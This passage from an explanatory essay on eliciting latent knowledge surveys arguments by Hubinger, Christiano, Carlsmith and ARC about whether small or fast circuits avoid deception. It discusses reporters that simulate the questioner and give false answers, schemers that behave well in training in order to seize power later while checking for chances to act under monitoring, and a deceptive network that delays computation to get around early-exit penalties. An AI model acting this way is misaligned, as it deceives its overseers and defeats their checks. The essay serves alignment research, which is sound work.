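One commenter observed that the proof uses neither facts about deception nor the assumption about search. C could stand for any property of a policy, and the proof needs only a set of tasks whose minimal circuit has that property on at least one of them. The commenter added that the converse is trivial, because a single task is also a set of tasks. The theorem therefore shows that two open questions are equivalent without answering either. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but replied that the story about search makes its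 assumptions believable in the case of deception.

For question answering, let C(π, x) mean that π answers question x by simulating the questioner. The proof then gives this result: if the smallest circuit for some set of question-answering tasks simulates the questioner on at least one of them, there is a single task whose smallest circuit does so too. (Hubinger writes C as a test of what a policy does in each state, while simulation is a fact about how it does it. This makes no difference, because the two tasks have the same minimal circuit, gate for gate.)

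To use the result, we need a reason to think such a set exists, and there are two candidates. The smallest circuit might simulate the questioner because this takes fewer gates than translating the predictor's concepts, as in the example of a predictor with ten trillion nodes. No inner search is then needed, and merging the tasks adds nothing. Alternatively, honest translation might take fewer gates, but the smallest circuit might train an answerer as it runs, and that training might select a simulator. Hubinger's argument matters in this second case because it shows how a dishonest answerer could arise even though an honest one would be smaller. It assumes that training an answerer takes fewer gates than storing the translations, and that the inner training favours the simulator, for instance because it selects for short descriptions and the simulator's is shorter.

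The original argument for the conjecture carries over less well. It relies on removing a circuit's reasoning about whether to perform well, and a questioner simulator does no such reasoning. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* describes the simulator as working out answers in roughly the way people do, and warns against thinking that it wants to look good to them. Hubinger draws a related distinction in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). A language model that has often seen people make a certain programming mistake may reproduce it even if, in some sense, it knows the correct code. He calls this dishonest but not deceptively aligned, because the model isn't trying to achieve something later by behaving well now.

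A proof of Christiano's conjecture could therefore leave the question about reporters open. If a simulator's inference produces the right answers in training, deleting the gates that perform it would lower the score. We could remove them only by getting the same answers with fewer gates, so we would still need to know whether inference or translation takes fewer. However, the two problems have the same general form. Christiano and colleagues note that both require a penalty that favours an honest policy over another with the same loss.

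### A reporter that trains a reporter

If the predictor never changes, a reporter gains little by learning as it runs, because the translation is always the same and a circuit can store it once. The 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge also considers predictors that themselves learn as they run. Such a predictor might contain a learning algorithm that builds a new *inner model* for each situation. Most of the system's knowledge about the vault would then be in the inner model, which doesn't exist until the system runs.

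A fixed dictionary might not be enough to read this inner model, since its variables could mean different things each time. The outer reporter could instead train an *inner reporter* on the spot. It would need example answers, and the obvious source is an account of what a human would say in easy cases. The developers' original problem then recurs inside the system, because an honest inner reporter and one that simulates the questioner both fit the examples. The outer reporter's answer on the night of the perfect photograph depends on how it chooses between them.

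This is a natural example of Hubinger's construction. Translating each inner model is a separate task. The outer reporter can store a translation for each possible inner model if there are few, but training an inner reporter may take fewer gates if there are many. The developers' penalty on the outer reporter's size favors a training method that takes few gates, but not necessarily one that leads to an honest inner reporter.

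Christiano and colleagues hope to handle such cases recursively, by applying a successful method to the inner model as well. They point out that this is more complicated for systems that reason in a scratch space, a working memory in which they can write and run algorithms, because such an algorithm may build up knowledge that the model that wrote it lacks. Developers then have two smaller versions of the original problem, one for the inner model and one for the algorithm. Christiano and colleagues expect that the practical measures they recommend would almost certainly break down for large enough models of this kind, and they are pessimistic about them without further research.

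### Passing the preference inwards

In 2021 Christiano called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question. He then asked more narrowly whether the search for minimal circuits can itself cause deception, or whether something else is always responsible. In Hubinger's example, the deceptive policy comes from the inner search, which doesn't select for small circuits. If selecting for small circuits doesn't itself cause deception, the remaining task is to make inner searches select in the same way.

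Christiano outlined how this could happen. Suppose developers have a "safe" search that penalizes computation, never produces deception, and performs as well as other methods. They use it to find a model M. Inside M, an unsafe search finds a second model X, which fits some past data and then makes a long-range forecast. The person evaluating the forecast can't check it directly, so the best evidence in its favour is that X fitted the past data well.

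M could instead have used the safe search and found another model, X\*, that fits the same data. An evaluator who understands the reasons for safe search would trust X\* over X wherever their forecasts differ. Training M on the evaluator's judgements therefore rewards M for searching safely. The plan works only if safe search is competitive and the evaluator can tell which method M used. Christiano thought it was totally unclear whether a preference for speed could work recursively like this, but he found it plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample shouldn't discourage people from pursuing the approach.

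Hubinger calls the general difficulty "forwarding the guarantee". A post written under his mentorship in late 2021 suggested that the ordinary penalty might partly do this by itself, because the inner learner runs inside the system whose time developers penalize. Whether it does depends on how often the system uses what it learns. Suppose a quick search takes a billion steps and finds an answerer that needs a million steps per question, while a more careful search takes 1.5 billion steps and finds one that needs 10,000. The totals are:

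| Questions per search | Quick search | Careful search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 billion steps | 1.501 billion steps |
| 1,000 | 2 billion steps | 1.51 billion steps |

The penalty starts to favour the faster answerer at about 505 questions; with fewer, saving time on the search matters more. A circuit limits its policies differently. It needs enough gates to run the slowest policy its search might return, so it can save gates by capping the length of every policy. As in the example of the simulated person, this leaves time to spare on easy inputs.

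*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022), another post that Hubinger supervised, argues for penalizing average computation because a cap leaves this spare time. It describes two ways to do this in neural networks. In *pondering*, a network can run several times on one task, using its previous output as notes, and training penalizes the average number of runs. In *early exiting*, developers attach an output to each layer and penalize the network for answering from later ones. A network that is already deceptive might get around early exiting by delaying an essential step until the last layers, which would give it more time to compute.

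The post's main argument resembles Christiano's. For every program that misbehaves during training, there should be an honest program that does the same useful work and nothing else, and so uses less computation. The post describes Hubinger's exception, in which the fastest solution is a search that favours deceptive models, as possible but unlikely. It adds that memory weakens the penalty on computation, because a program that can store its plans doesn't have to work them out again.

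This argument has a gap when applied to question answering. The post defines misbehaviour to exclude anything that contributes to good performance. A simulator's inference about the questioner contributes to every correct training answer, so it doesn't count as misbehaviour, and the twin that omits this inference can't answer the questions.

### How much does scheming cost?

These arguments imply that deception takes extra computation, but not how much. Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), tries to estimate this for *schemers*, models that perform well in training as a way to gain power later. A schemer has to work out that performing well serves its goal and keep checking for a chance to act. If it also undermines its developers in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught. Carlsmith finds it plausible that working out the value of performing well is easy. Checking for opportunities could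 be much harder if people are monitoring the model closely and setting traps for it.

However, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including one that is simpler to represent than the goal its developers intended. Carlsmith compares the parameters saved by a simpler goal with the computation used to decide to scheme. He considers a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If deciding to scheme takes at least ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. He supposes that a concept such as honesty takes up at most a millionth of a trillion-parameter model, so a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He would be surprised if this saving outweighed the extra computation, which is a thousand times larger as a percentage.

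Carlsmith calls the calculation initial and hazy. A percentage of computation and a percentage of parameters aren't in the same units, and nobody knows how training trades one against the other. The ten steps might also run alongside useful work, which would add gates but no time. A model with memory might decide to scheme once and store the conclusion. He notes that training could then keep the stored conclusion and remove the goal that led to it, which is the shortcut in Christiano's original argument.

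Either difference might be too small to matter in practice. Carlsmith thinks both could be outweighed by the effects of choices such as when to stop training or how large a scratchpad to provide. The size of the difference doesn't affect the conjecture, since a circuit with even one unnecessary gate isn't minimal.

His estimate has little bearing on questioner simulators, because they don't have to decide to scheme or watch for an opportunity. But one of his more general points does apply to them, which is that an innocent suspect can just remember what happened, while a guilty one has to invent a story and keep it consistent. Likewise, an honest reporter can look up what the predictor has worked out instead of constructing the questioner's view of events, although the lookup may take longer if the predictor is enormous.

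## The smallest circuit that reads answers out of a predictor

In 2021 Christiano applied the idea behind minimal circuits to the reporter alone. Developers look for the smallest circuit that turns the predictor's internal state into good answers, while the predictor itself can be as large and slow as forecasting requires. He said the approach seemed kind of silly but was probably worth exploring.

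### The proposal

Developers first train a model F to predict Y from X, such as the rest of a video from its beginning and a plan, and then leave F fixed. Let Z(X) be all of F's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its forecast. A second model, the *extractor* E, takes these activations and a question Q and outputs an answer. The complete question-answering system is

G(X, Q) = E(Z(X), Q)

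Among the extractors that answer well, developers choose the smallest or fastest.

Christiano had two kinds of predictor in mind. One simulates low-level physics, so E has to recognize a cat from the physical state instead of from pixels. The other deduces consequences from statements supplied by an opaque "intuition module", so E has to translate F's internal language into ordinary language.

Developers could test extractors by comparing their answers with people's, or by asking people whether some other answer would be much better. Either method works only for questions whose answers people can judge, at least in hindsight. The chosen extractor then has to answer other questions correctly without having been tested on them.

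One reason to expect that a small honest extractor exists is that F has to use its own information. If F makes deductions from sentences in an internal language, some part of F must be able to read those sentences quickly. But Christiano pointed out that the parts of F develop together and can adapt to one another, while E has to read whatever F produces. He also noted that F may reuse the same weights many times and take a long time to interpret its own representations, which a penalty on size or time discourages in E. He expected that in practice developers would have to train E alongside F, because F's finished state might be too arcane for E to learn to decode from scratch.

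### Hard-coding the questioner

Christiano hoped that the smallest E would never run a model of a person, because hard-coding all the facts about how people answer questions would be faster. This reasoning resembles his argument that minimal circuits are not deceptive.

The resemblance is imperfect, though, because removing a deceptive circuit's reasoning about its goals makes the circuit harmless. Hard-coding a questioner simulator's conclusions doesn't fix it, since the conclusions themselves are the problem.

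Suppose the questioner concludes that the diamond is in the vault whenever the screen shows it, no edge of a photograph is visible, and the alarm is silent. The simulator in our earlier example takes a million steps of inference to reach this conclusion. If F's activations already include the three signals, a circuit can reach it with four gates: two NOTs, for the edge and the alarm, and two ANDs. This circuit doesn't simulate anyone, but it still answers "yes" on the night of the perfect photograph.

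An honest extractor also needs hard-coded facts about people, such as what they mean by "in the vault". The problem is hard-coded facts about what people conclude from a video. A size penalty doesn't distinguish between the two, so even if Christiano was right that E wouldn't simulate the questioner, E could still give the questioner's answers.

### Answers that the predictor has already computed

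Christiano thought the biggest problem was that F might compute the wrong answers itself. Suppose a guard watches the same screen as the questioner and writes "diamond present" or "diamond missing" in a logbook. A receptionist reads the logbook and sometimes walks past the camera to call the police. To forecast the video, F has to predict what the guard writes.

E can now answer questions about the diamond by copying the guard's note, which takes one wire and no gates. An honest extractor that tests whether two of F's variables are equal needs four gates: an OR, a NOT, an AND, and a final OR. The guard is right on every night that people can label, so both circuits fit the data, but the wire is smaller. On the night of the photograph, the guard writes "diamond present", and the wire copies that answer.

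Simulating a person from scratch might take a million steps, but copying the result of a simulation that F has already run takes almost none. So the comparison between simulation and translation in the section on running time doesn't show which extractor is smaller.

Christiano listed several ways in which F might come to contain convenient answers:

- People in the world may happen to be thinking about how the questioner would answer, and F predicts them.
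- An adversary may work out answers that score well in training and write them where F has to predict them. E learns to copy the adversary, who can then write something false when it matters.
- Nobody may compute the full answers, but F may contain useful pieces, such as a model of how people interpret a video, and E can save computation by reusing them.
- F may need to predict the output of other question-answering systems, and the simplest way to do so may be to compute which answers would score best.

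He didn't know whether any of these was likely. But he thought it was a bad idea to rely on F never computing something inconvenient, and he saw no chance of the proposal working in the worst case.

One possible defence is that F runs before anyone asks a question, so it would have to contain answers to every question that E might receive. The guard's logbook, which covers only the diamond, would not be enough. But Christiano feared that this defence would fail, because F could translate much of its internal state into ordinary language, and E could look up answers in the text.

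Developers could also make the answers harder to check. If the people who judge E's answers consult an AI as large as F, a person or program inside F's model of the world may be unable to work out answers that pass. Christiano suggested this only as a possibility, and it might help with only some questions. The approach also doesn't require a separate extractor.

The defence he most wanted to pursue uses the order in which F computes things. Suppose an attacker sees a cat and writes "There is a cat in the room", hoping that E will learn to copy the sentence. F can predict the sentence only after it has predicted the cat. A rule that favours earlier activations would therefore favour F's prediction of the cat over its prediction of the sentence.

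### Giving up shared parameters

Christiano's most fundamental reason for doubting the proposal was that it gives up parameter sharing between E and the model of people inside F. Both need to represent what words mean, and storing this information once takes fewer resources to train than storing it twice. If developers force E to learn everything separately, training keeps pushing towards some way of eliminating the duplicate parameters. He thought a safe design shouldn't have to resist that pressure.

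He considered three ways to share the information deliberately. Developers could base both E and the model of people on a common account of language, check the two against each other, or build E from parts of the model of people. He found a common account the most intuitive, but F might represent people as a mess of firing neurons, with no simple account of language that can be separated out. Even if a common account existed, developers would have to ensure that training used it to answer honestly rather than to imitate people.

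This objection is weaker when F has nothing to do with people. If F simulates only physics, it contains no model of a speaker for E to share. Christiano later returned to the proposal for such cases, where the difficulty is translating between two sets of concepts.

### Charging for everything behind an answer

A natural way to favour an extractor E that reads the facts over one that reads a description of them is to count all the computation that leads to E's answer, including F's part. F's part includes simulating the vault, the camera, and the guard if E uses the guard's note, but only the vault if E reads the diamond's position.

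But E can reduce this penalty by ignoring F. Training selects F for good forecasts and a short description, so F may be slow, like the loop in our first comparison of length and size. If F's steps count as much as E's own, E does better by recomputing everything with a faster method. This produces a second model of the world, optimized for speed, and developers lose the benefit of reading what F already contains. Christiano set the approach aside for this reason.

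Christiano and colleagues returned to it in their report at the end of 2021. They added a separate penalty for the reporter's computation, which is large if the reporter rebuilds F's results from F's inputs. Their version failed for a different reason. A robber's tampering can settle what the questioner will believe before it is settled whether the theft will happen.

### A circuit that outputs a whole set of beliefs

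Christiano's next repair replaces the extractor with a circuit C(X) that takes the same input as F and outputs a full set of beliefs about the situation. C may reuse hardly any weights, so its description length is almost the same as the amount of computation it does. Its beliefs about Y must match F's forecast, and all its beliefs must be consistent with one another, even where a person can't tell which are true. Developers then look for the best trade-off between the circuit's size and its usefulness, though Christiano wasn't sure how this step would work.

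The intended circuit follows F's computation and translates the results into ordinary language. Christiano tested the idea on a version of the logbook problem in which someone in F's world model has written plausible beliefs on a slip of paper. C could simply read them off.

If the slip doesn't affect Y, the smallest circuit doesn't need to include it. C can do the writer's calculation and leave out the writer, the pen, and the paper. The same applies if the slip affects Y but already states the correct Y.

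The remaining case is a slip that affects Y without stating it. Suppose the slip says the diamond was in the vault at midnight, and a guard reads it and goes home. In the morning the thief's photograph falls off the camera, and the video shows an empty pedestal. C has to match this forecast, so its beliefs include the guard's departure and the empty pedestal. If it also believes that nobody entered after midnight, it can't consistently believe that the diamond was there at midnight. Christiano thought cases like this had a good chance of producing a contradiction that developers could penalize.

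However, removing the slip only stops C from saving gates by copying it. If the slip's writer worked out what the questioner would believe, C can still do that calculation itself, so the question is again whether simulation or translation takes fewer gates. The contradiction also depends on C reporting everything else correctly. C might report that somebody entered after midnight, and as with the consistency checks discussed earlier, a consistent false story may take fewer gates than the truth.

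C also needs many gates. It has to reproduce F's computation without reusing weights, so any loop in F becomes a long chain of separate gates in C.

### Charging for explanations

In Christiano's last version, the penalty applies to explaining why the questioner's general knowledge is true of F's model, and no longer to the computation behind each answer.

The questioner knows many relationships between familiar things, such as that dogs bark at cats. Developers look for a correspondence that finds dogs, cats, and barking in F, and for an explanation of why the relationship holds there. An explanation might consist of simulating dogs near cats and checking that they bark. The description of the correspondence can be any length, but evaluating the correspondence and simulating the explanations should take as little computation as possible.

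To make this more precise, Christiano assumed that both F and the questioner use Bayesian networks. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each node v in the questioner's network, choose some nodes N(v) in the predictor's network and a function f_v that computes v from their values. For the questioner's observations, f_v must copy the predictor's own observations unchanged.
2. For each v, choose a set S(v) of the predictor's nodes as the explanation. It must include N(v), and also N(u) for every node u that v depends on in the questioner's network.
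3. Simulate only the nodes in S(v). If a node depends on anything outside S(v), give it a random value, and compute the rest in the usual way. Then use the functions from step 1 to translate the results, and check that v depends on its parents with exactly the probabilities that the questioner expects.
4. Add the computation needed to simulate all the explanations to the computation needed to evaluate all the functions. Choose the combination with the lowest total.

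Christiano also considered requiring the functions to agree with labelled answers, but wasn't sure about it.

### An example with three nodes

Suppose the predictor's network has three nodes in a chain. The diamond's position determines whether the video shows it, and the video determines what the guard writes. Simulating the position takes 10 steps, the video 100, and the guard 1,000. The questioner's network has two nodes, "the diamond is in the vault" and "the video shows the diamond". The questioner expects the diamond to be in the vault on 99% of nights and the video to show it on exactly those nights. For now, both beliefs are correct.

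The video is an observation, so the correspondence has to copy it. There are three candidate rules for "the diamond is in the vault". The honest rule tests the position, which takes four steps. The simulator's rule computes what the questioner would conclude from the video, which takes 1,000 steps. The copying rule reads the guard's note, which takes no steps.

Each rule needs an explanation of why the diamond is in the vault on 99% of nights. Simulating the position is enough for the honest rule. The copying rule can't use the note alone, because the algorithm would then choose the note at random, and it would read "present" half the time. Adding the video doesn't help, since the algorithm would choose the video at random instead. The copying rule therefore needs the whole chain, which takes 1,110 steps.

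Each rule also has to explain why the video shows the diamond exactly when it is in the vault. The honest rule needs the position and the video, which take 110 steps to compute. The copying rule needs the video and the guard, which take 1,100. The simulator's rule needs only the video, because it computes both of the questioner's nodes from it.

| Rule for "the diamond is in the vault" | Evaluate the rule | Explain the 99% | Explain the link to the video | Total steps |
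|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the diamond's position | 4 | 10 | 110 | 124 |
| Reason from the video | 1,000 | 110 | 100 | 1,210 |
| Copy the guard's note | 0 | 1,110 | 1,100 | 2,210 |

If developers penalized only the evaluation of the rule, copying would receive the smallest penalty. Here it receives the largest, because both explanations have to include the guard's reasoning. Performing that reasoning once, inside the rule, would reduce the penalty, and looking at the diamond would reduce it further.

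The algorithm also disfavors recomputing F from scratch. The correspondence must copy F's own observations, and explaining how they depend on the questioner's other concepts requires the part of F that produces them, so a faster substitute for F would only add computation. Christiano hoped this argument would hold up but wasn't certain, because the explanation can omit anything in F that doesn't lead to the observations.

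### When the questioner is wrong about the camera

The example assumes a reliable camera. Suppose instead that in one theft out of 100, a photograph keeps the diamond on the screen. If the questioner knows this, the algorithm works even better. Under the honest rule, the video shows the diamond on 1% of the nights when it is gone, as the questioner expects. Under the other two rules it never does, so both fail the test in step 3.

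But suppose the questioner believes that the camera never misleads, and has estimated from the videos that the diamond is there on 99.01% of nights. The honest rule fails, because F's model includes thefts that the video doesn't show. The other two rules pass, and the simulator's is the smaller of the two. An exact test against the questioner's beliefs therefore selects the questioner simulator in the case where honesty matters.

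Christiano recognized that an exact match was unrealistic, since people's models aren't accurate. Developers would need to weigh the quality of the match against the computation the explanation requires. In our example, the honest rule takes 1,086 fewer steps than the simulator's rule, and its largest error is 0.01 in one probability. It would be chosen if the developers accepted that error to save that many steps, but the algorithm doesn't specify how much error to accept for each step saved.

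He also listed other problems. Random values are a poor substitute for the missing parts of a simulation. If the algorithm instead drew each node's values at their usual frequencies, the guard's note alone would read "present" on 99% of nights, so the explanation would no longer need the position or the video. Developers might also want to preserve the usual correlations between nodes, but then an explanation could assume that the guard is accurate, which is what it is supposed to explain.

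Overlap between explanations is another difficulty. The algorithm adds a penalty for a node every time an explanation uses it. This penalizes copying heavily, because the guard's reasoning appears in the explanation of everything the guard gets right. But honest explanations overlap too. In the example, the algorithm penalizes the diamond's position twice, and in a realistic network it might penalize some nodes thousands of times. Training could then favour a strange correspondence whose explanations happen to overlap less.

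Christiano planned to look next for cases in which generating the observations and reasoning from them takes less computation than translation. One possible case uses the enormous predictor from the section on running time. If testing the diamond's position takes a million steps instead of four, the total for honest translation rises to 1,000,120, well above the simulator's 1,210. Counting explanations toward the total penalizes copying a person inside F, but it doesn't guarantee that translating takes less computation than simulating the questioner.

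He also sketched a more general version that drops the assumption about Bayesian networks. Developers would train a question-answerer on many questions about hidden facts and add a penalty for the computation needed to verify that its answers are consistent. This would avoid several technical problems, but he didn't know how to define consistency or what would count as verifying it. He regarded the second question as a basic philosophical problem for both versions.

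### How Christiano's estimates changed

Christiano became more hopeful as he worked through these repairs. He first called the idea of preferring earlier activations probably doomed. After the belief-set circuit, he still thought that probably nothing of the kind could work, but he considered two proposals viable. The explanation-cost algorithm made him "significantly more optimistic", though he still thought success was less likely than not. He was more optimistic because the algorithm penalizes computation instead of length, keeps the correspondences for different concepts mostly separate, and requires explanations for correlations.

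The report on eliciting latent knowledge, published that December, addresses the wider problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, however training has shaped its internals. He put the chance that a solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. Christiano and colleagues had at first thought the hard part was finding any training loss that favored the honest reporter. By the end of the report, several of their techniques seemed to handle the simplest version of that problem. They no longer knew whether any fundamental difficulty remained, but they had no method that worked in the worst case.

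### From small circuits to explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later stopped searching for a penalty that selects the honest reporter, but it remained interested in explanations. In November 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returned to the diamond example. Developers collect data from nights without tampering and find the normal reason why the predictor expects the video to show a diamond. On a new night, they check whether the same reason still explains the forecast. It does not if the predictor expects the video to show a diamond because of a photograph.

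This approach may never need to answer a question in words, so it avoids comparing the size of a translation with the size of a simulated questioner. Like the 2021 algorithm, it requires an explanation of a regularity, but the regularity is in the predictor's output rather than in the questioner's beliefs about the world. The difficulty is defining an explanation precisely enough for a computer to find and check one. The Alignment Research Center described a related problem as central to its approach. That problem is how to formalize reasoning that presumes quantities are independent until there is evidence otherwise.

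Two years later, the Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* reviewed the many methods in the 2021 report. Some were loosely related to ARC's newer work on explanations, but most were "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing".

In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling as a way of understanding a network's outputs (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025, *Competing with sampling*). Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results, which reveals little about failures too rare to appear in the sample. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues conjectured a *matching sampling principle*, and Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, states an average-case version: for any architecture and degree of precision, some method that analyses the network's workings does at least as well as sampling, averaged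 over random networks of that kind. One of ARC's best results so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of random network more efficiently than sampling does.

As Winer describes the plan for using such methods, developers would track the structure that training adds to a model, use it to improve an estimate of how often the model will fail catastrophically, and train the model to lower that estimate. They could also check whether outputs look good for the right reasons, which he lists as optional, but no step involves selecting a small or fast reporter.

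The plan also rejects an assumption behind the extractor, that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Winer explains "mechanistic" analysis as never making this assumption. Developers rely on it when they choose the smallest circuit that answers well on labelled nights, and their only support for it is the hope that small circuits generalize honestly.

Whether ARC can find the explanations it needs is disputed. A researcher who left in January 2025 became very sceptical of the agenda, partly because some regularities, such as "Obama" following "Barack", have no deeper explanation and must be accepted as facts about the data. He asked how a method could accept those without also accepting "the model behaves nicely" as a brute fact. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now expects to explain everything inside a purely computational system, and to accept only simple facts about the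 outside data. That should exclude "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself. He acknowledged that separating facts about the data from the workings of the model is still an unfinished task.

By then Christiano had returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the agenda as two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding explanations for neural networks is practical, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He regards the agenda as a backup plan, and guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. In *Paul Christiano*, a November interview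 by Patel (2026), he says no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

Success would let developers understand why a question-answerer's answers are accurate and predict when they would stop being accurate. Christiano's example is a model that is honest only when it believes it is in training. He also still believes that explanations could help define a training loss in terms of what causes a regularity. Developers could then reward a safe-looking video only when a safe diamond causes it. ARC has spent little time on that idea recently because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

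## Understanding the questioner's words without adopting the questioner's beliefs

A reporter has to work out what a question means before it can answer, a step we have taken for granted so far. The question's meaning sometimes depends on what the questioner believes, even when the belief is false. An honest reporter may therefore need to model some of the same beliefs that a questioner simulator does, without basing its answer on them.

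### The man with the martini glass

Keith Donnellan's *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966) gives the example of a party guest who sees a man holding a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass contains only water, but the guest has still asked about a particular man, and anyone who knows him can answer.

Donnellan contrasts the guest with the chairman of the local Teetotalers Union, who hears that a man is drinking a martini at the union's annual party and asks the same question. The chairman has nobody particular in mind, so if the information is wrong, the question has no straightforward answer. The guest uses the description *referentially*, to point someone out, while the chairman uses it *attributively*, to ask about whoever fits it. Since the words are identical, a reporter can tell the two questions apart only if it models something in the speaker's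 mind.

To answer the guest, the reporter has to know that the guest has mistaken the water for a martini. If another man, out of sight on the terrace, really is drinking a martini, a reporter that only matched the description against the facts would answer about the man on the terrace instead of the man the guest meant.

Some philosophers would say this reporter understood the sentence correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bertrand Russell analyzed "the F is G" as meaning that there is an F, there is at most one, and every F is G. On this analysis, the description picks out the man on the terrace. Saul Kripke defended Russell against Donnellan by separating the person the words denote from the person the speaker wants to talk about. Leth (2020), in *Speaker's Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction*, argues that hearers are only ever concerned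 with the second. A reporter doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the guest wants to know about the man with the water whichever man the words denote.

The speaker's own beliefs may not be enough to identify the person, though. In another of Donnellan's examples, a visitor wants to see the man on the throne, whom he considers a usurper, and asks the man's followers, "Is the king in his countinghouse?" Nobody in the conversation has to believe the man is king, as long as the visitor expects the followers to understand who is meant. To interpret the question, a reporter has to model what the speaker expects other people to understand.

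Sometimes an honest reporter shouldn't answer the question as asked. Donnellan imagines seeing what looks like a man in the distance and asking, "Is the man carrying a walking stick the professor of history?" If the man is carrying an umbrella, the question still has an answer. If the figure is a rock, a plain "no" is misleading, and if it is a trick of the light, the question isn't about anything. Suppose a questioner asks whether the guard by the vault door is awake, but a thief has replaced the guard with a cardboard figure. An honest reporter should explain that there is no guard.

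### Concepts that rest on a mistake

The guest at the party is wrong about one glass, but questioners can also be wrong about what a word stands for. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that attributes flu to viruses, while the people it works for attribute it to *miasma*, or bad air. If ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only explanation people have for clusters of illness, the AI should say that miasma was present, because "miasma" is their word for the real cause of these clusters.

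Suppose that a bioterrorist looks up the guest list and poisons everyone on it. People might again infer miasma, but the AI should say there was none, because the poisoning only happens to produce the same pattern. A questioner simulator would report miasma in both cases, while an honest reporter would use the mistaken theory to find out what the word usually tracks, then check whether that thing is present.

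This procedure assumes that we can separate what people mean by a word from what they believe about it. Suppose they also think miasma always smells, and a room smells of drains but contains no virus. Having a smell could be part of what they mean by "miasma", or they could be wrong about miasma. W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that there is no sharp line between meaning and belief. Christiano and colleagues accept that the line is fuzzy in this case, and they wouldn't count a wrong answer about miasma as clear evidence that a training method had failed. They limit their project to questions whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening.

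An unfamiliar way of describing the world doesn't make a question ambiguous in this sense. Suppose an AI represents the world as constantly changing fields, and somebody asks whether a chair is the one they were sitting on a minute ago. If nothing has happened to the chair, the answer should be "yes", even though the AI may have no single variable for a chair. If someone has secretly swapped it for an identical one, "yes" would be clearly wrong. The questioner uses the idea of "the same chair" to explain why the chair looks the same as before, so an honest answer depends on whether that explanation is correct.

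### From words to a question, and from the question to the facts

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that hearers work out what a speaker means by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, which involves being truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as necessary. If a literal reading conflicts with this assumption, they look for another reading. Grice used the term *implicature* for what a speaker conveys this way beyond the literal words. For example, if someone asks a guard whether the diamond is safe and the guard replies "The alarm is on", the listener will probably conclude that the guard hasn't checked the diamond.

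The *rational speech act* model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns this reasoning into a calculation. Let u be the words and m a possible meaning. By Bayes' rule, the listener's probability for each meaning is

P(m | u) ∝ P(u | m) × P(m)

P(m) is how likely the speaker was to want to convey m in the first place, and P(u | m) is how likely a speaker with that meaning would be to choose these words. In the standard version, speakers prefer words that would lead a literal-minded listener to the right meaning and that take little effort to say:

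P(u | m) ∝ exp(α × [log P_literal(m | u) − cost(u)])

The number α measures how consistently speakers choose the best words. Speakers can only choose words based on what they believe about the situation, so a false belief can affect P(u | m).

Suppose the guest asks, "Can the man drinking a martini drive us home?" The man with the water is standing at the window. We consider three possible meanings and assume that the guest would never use these words for anything else:

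| The guest wants to know about | Prior | Chance of these words | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man at the window | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 80% |
| The man on the terrace | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5% |
| Whoever is drinking a martini | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 15% |

The chance of 0.32 depends on the guest's mistake. If the guest knew what was in both glasses, the chance that the guest would use these words might be 0.01 for the man at the window and 0.40 for the man on the terrace. With the other figures unchanged, the probability of being the person the guest meant would be 4% for the man at the window, 70% for the man on the terrace and 26% for whoever is drinking a martini. A reporter that ignored the guest's false belief would probably choose the wrong man.

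The reporter now passes the most probable question, "Can the man at the window drive us home?", to a separate step that consults the facts. This step finds water in his glass:

| Answerer | Whom the answer is about | What it consults | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | The man at the window | What is in his glass | Yes |
| Questioner simulator | The man at the window | What the guest thinks is in his glass | No |
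| Literal reader | The man on the terrace | What is in his glass | No |

The reporter may use the guest's belief to help decide which question to answer and to choose a helpful wording, such as "Yes, he's only drinking water". But the second step must look up what is in the glass, not what the guest believes is in it. If the guest asks about the belief itself, as in "What did I think he was drinking?", the second step must look up the belief instead.

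Separating the steps doesn't guarantee honesty, because a reporter can put the error into the interpretation. It could read "Is the diamond in the vault?" as "Does the video show the diamond in the vault?" and answer that question correctly. Both readings give the same answers on every night that people can label. One commentator on the 2021 report described the general problem in terms of logic, saying that a reporter can learn an interpretation of the predictor's internal state that makes all the teacher's answers true, even if it doesn't correspond to reality. The rational speech act model would count against the video reading, since a person who wanted to ask about the video would probably mention it, but training on labels rewards only matching answers.

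### What the interpreter adds to the size of the circuit

Christiano's formulas for the two reporters show how interpretation affects their size. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, he describes the simulator as using an indirect translation of the predictor's history s′:

c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

This works out what the questioner would observe if s′ were true, then what the questioner would conclude. For a single history, the two reporters compute

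honest: Answer(q, c(s′))

simulator: Answer(q, c\*(s′))

Knowledge of what words mean is in the shared function Answer, so its length cancels, as before.

But the martini question is a problem for the honest formula. Its function Answer receives a translation of the true state of the room, in which the only man drinking a martini is on the terrace. In the simulator, Answer receives the guest's picture of the room, so it finds the man the guest means but gives the wrong answer about him. An honest reporter that handles such questions needs c\* to interpret them and c to answer them. If it needs all of c\*, it contains the whole simulator and more.

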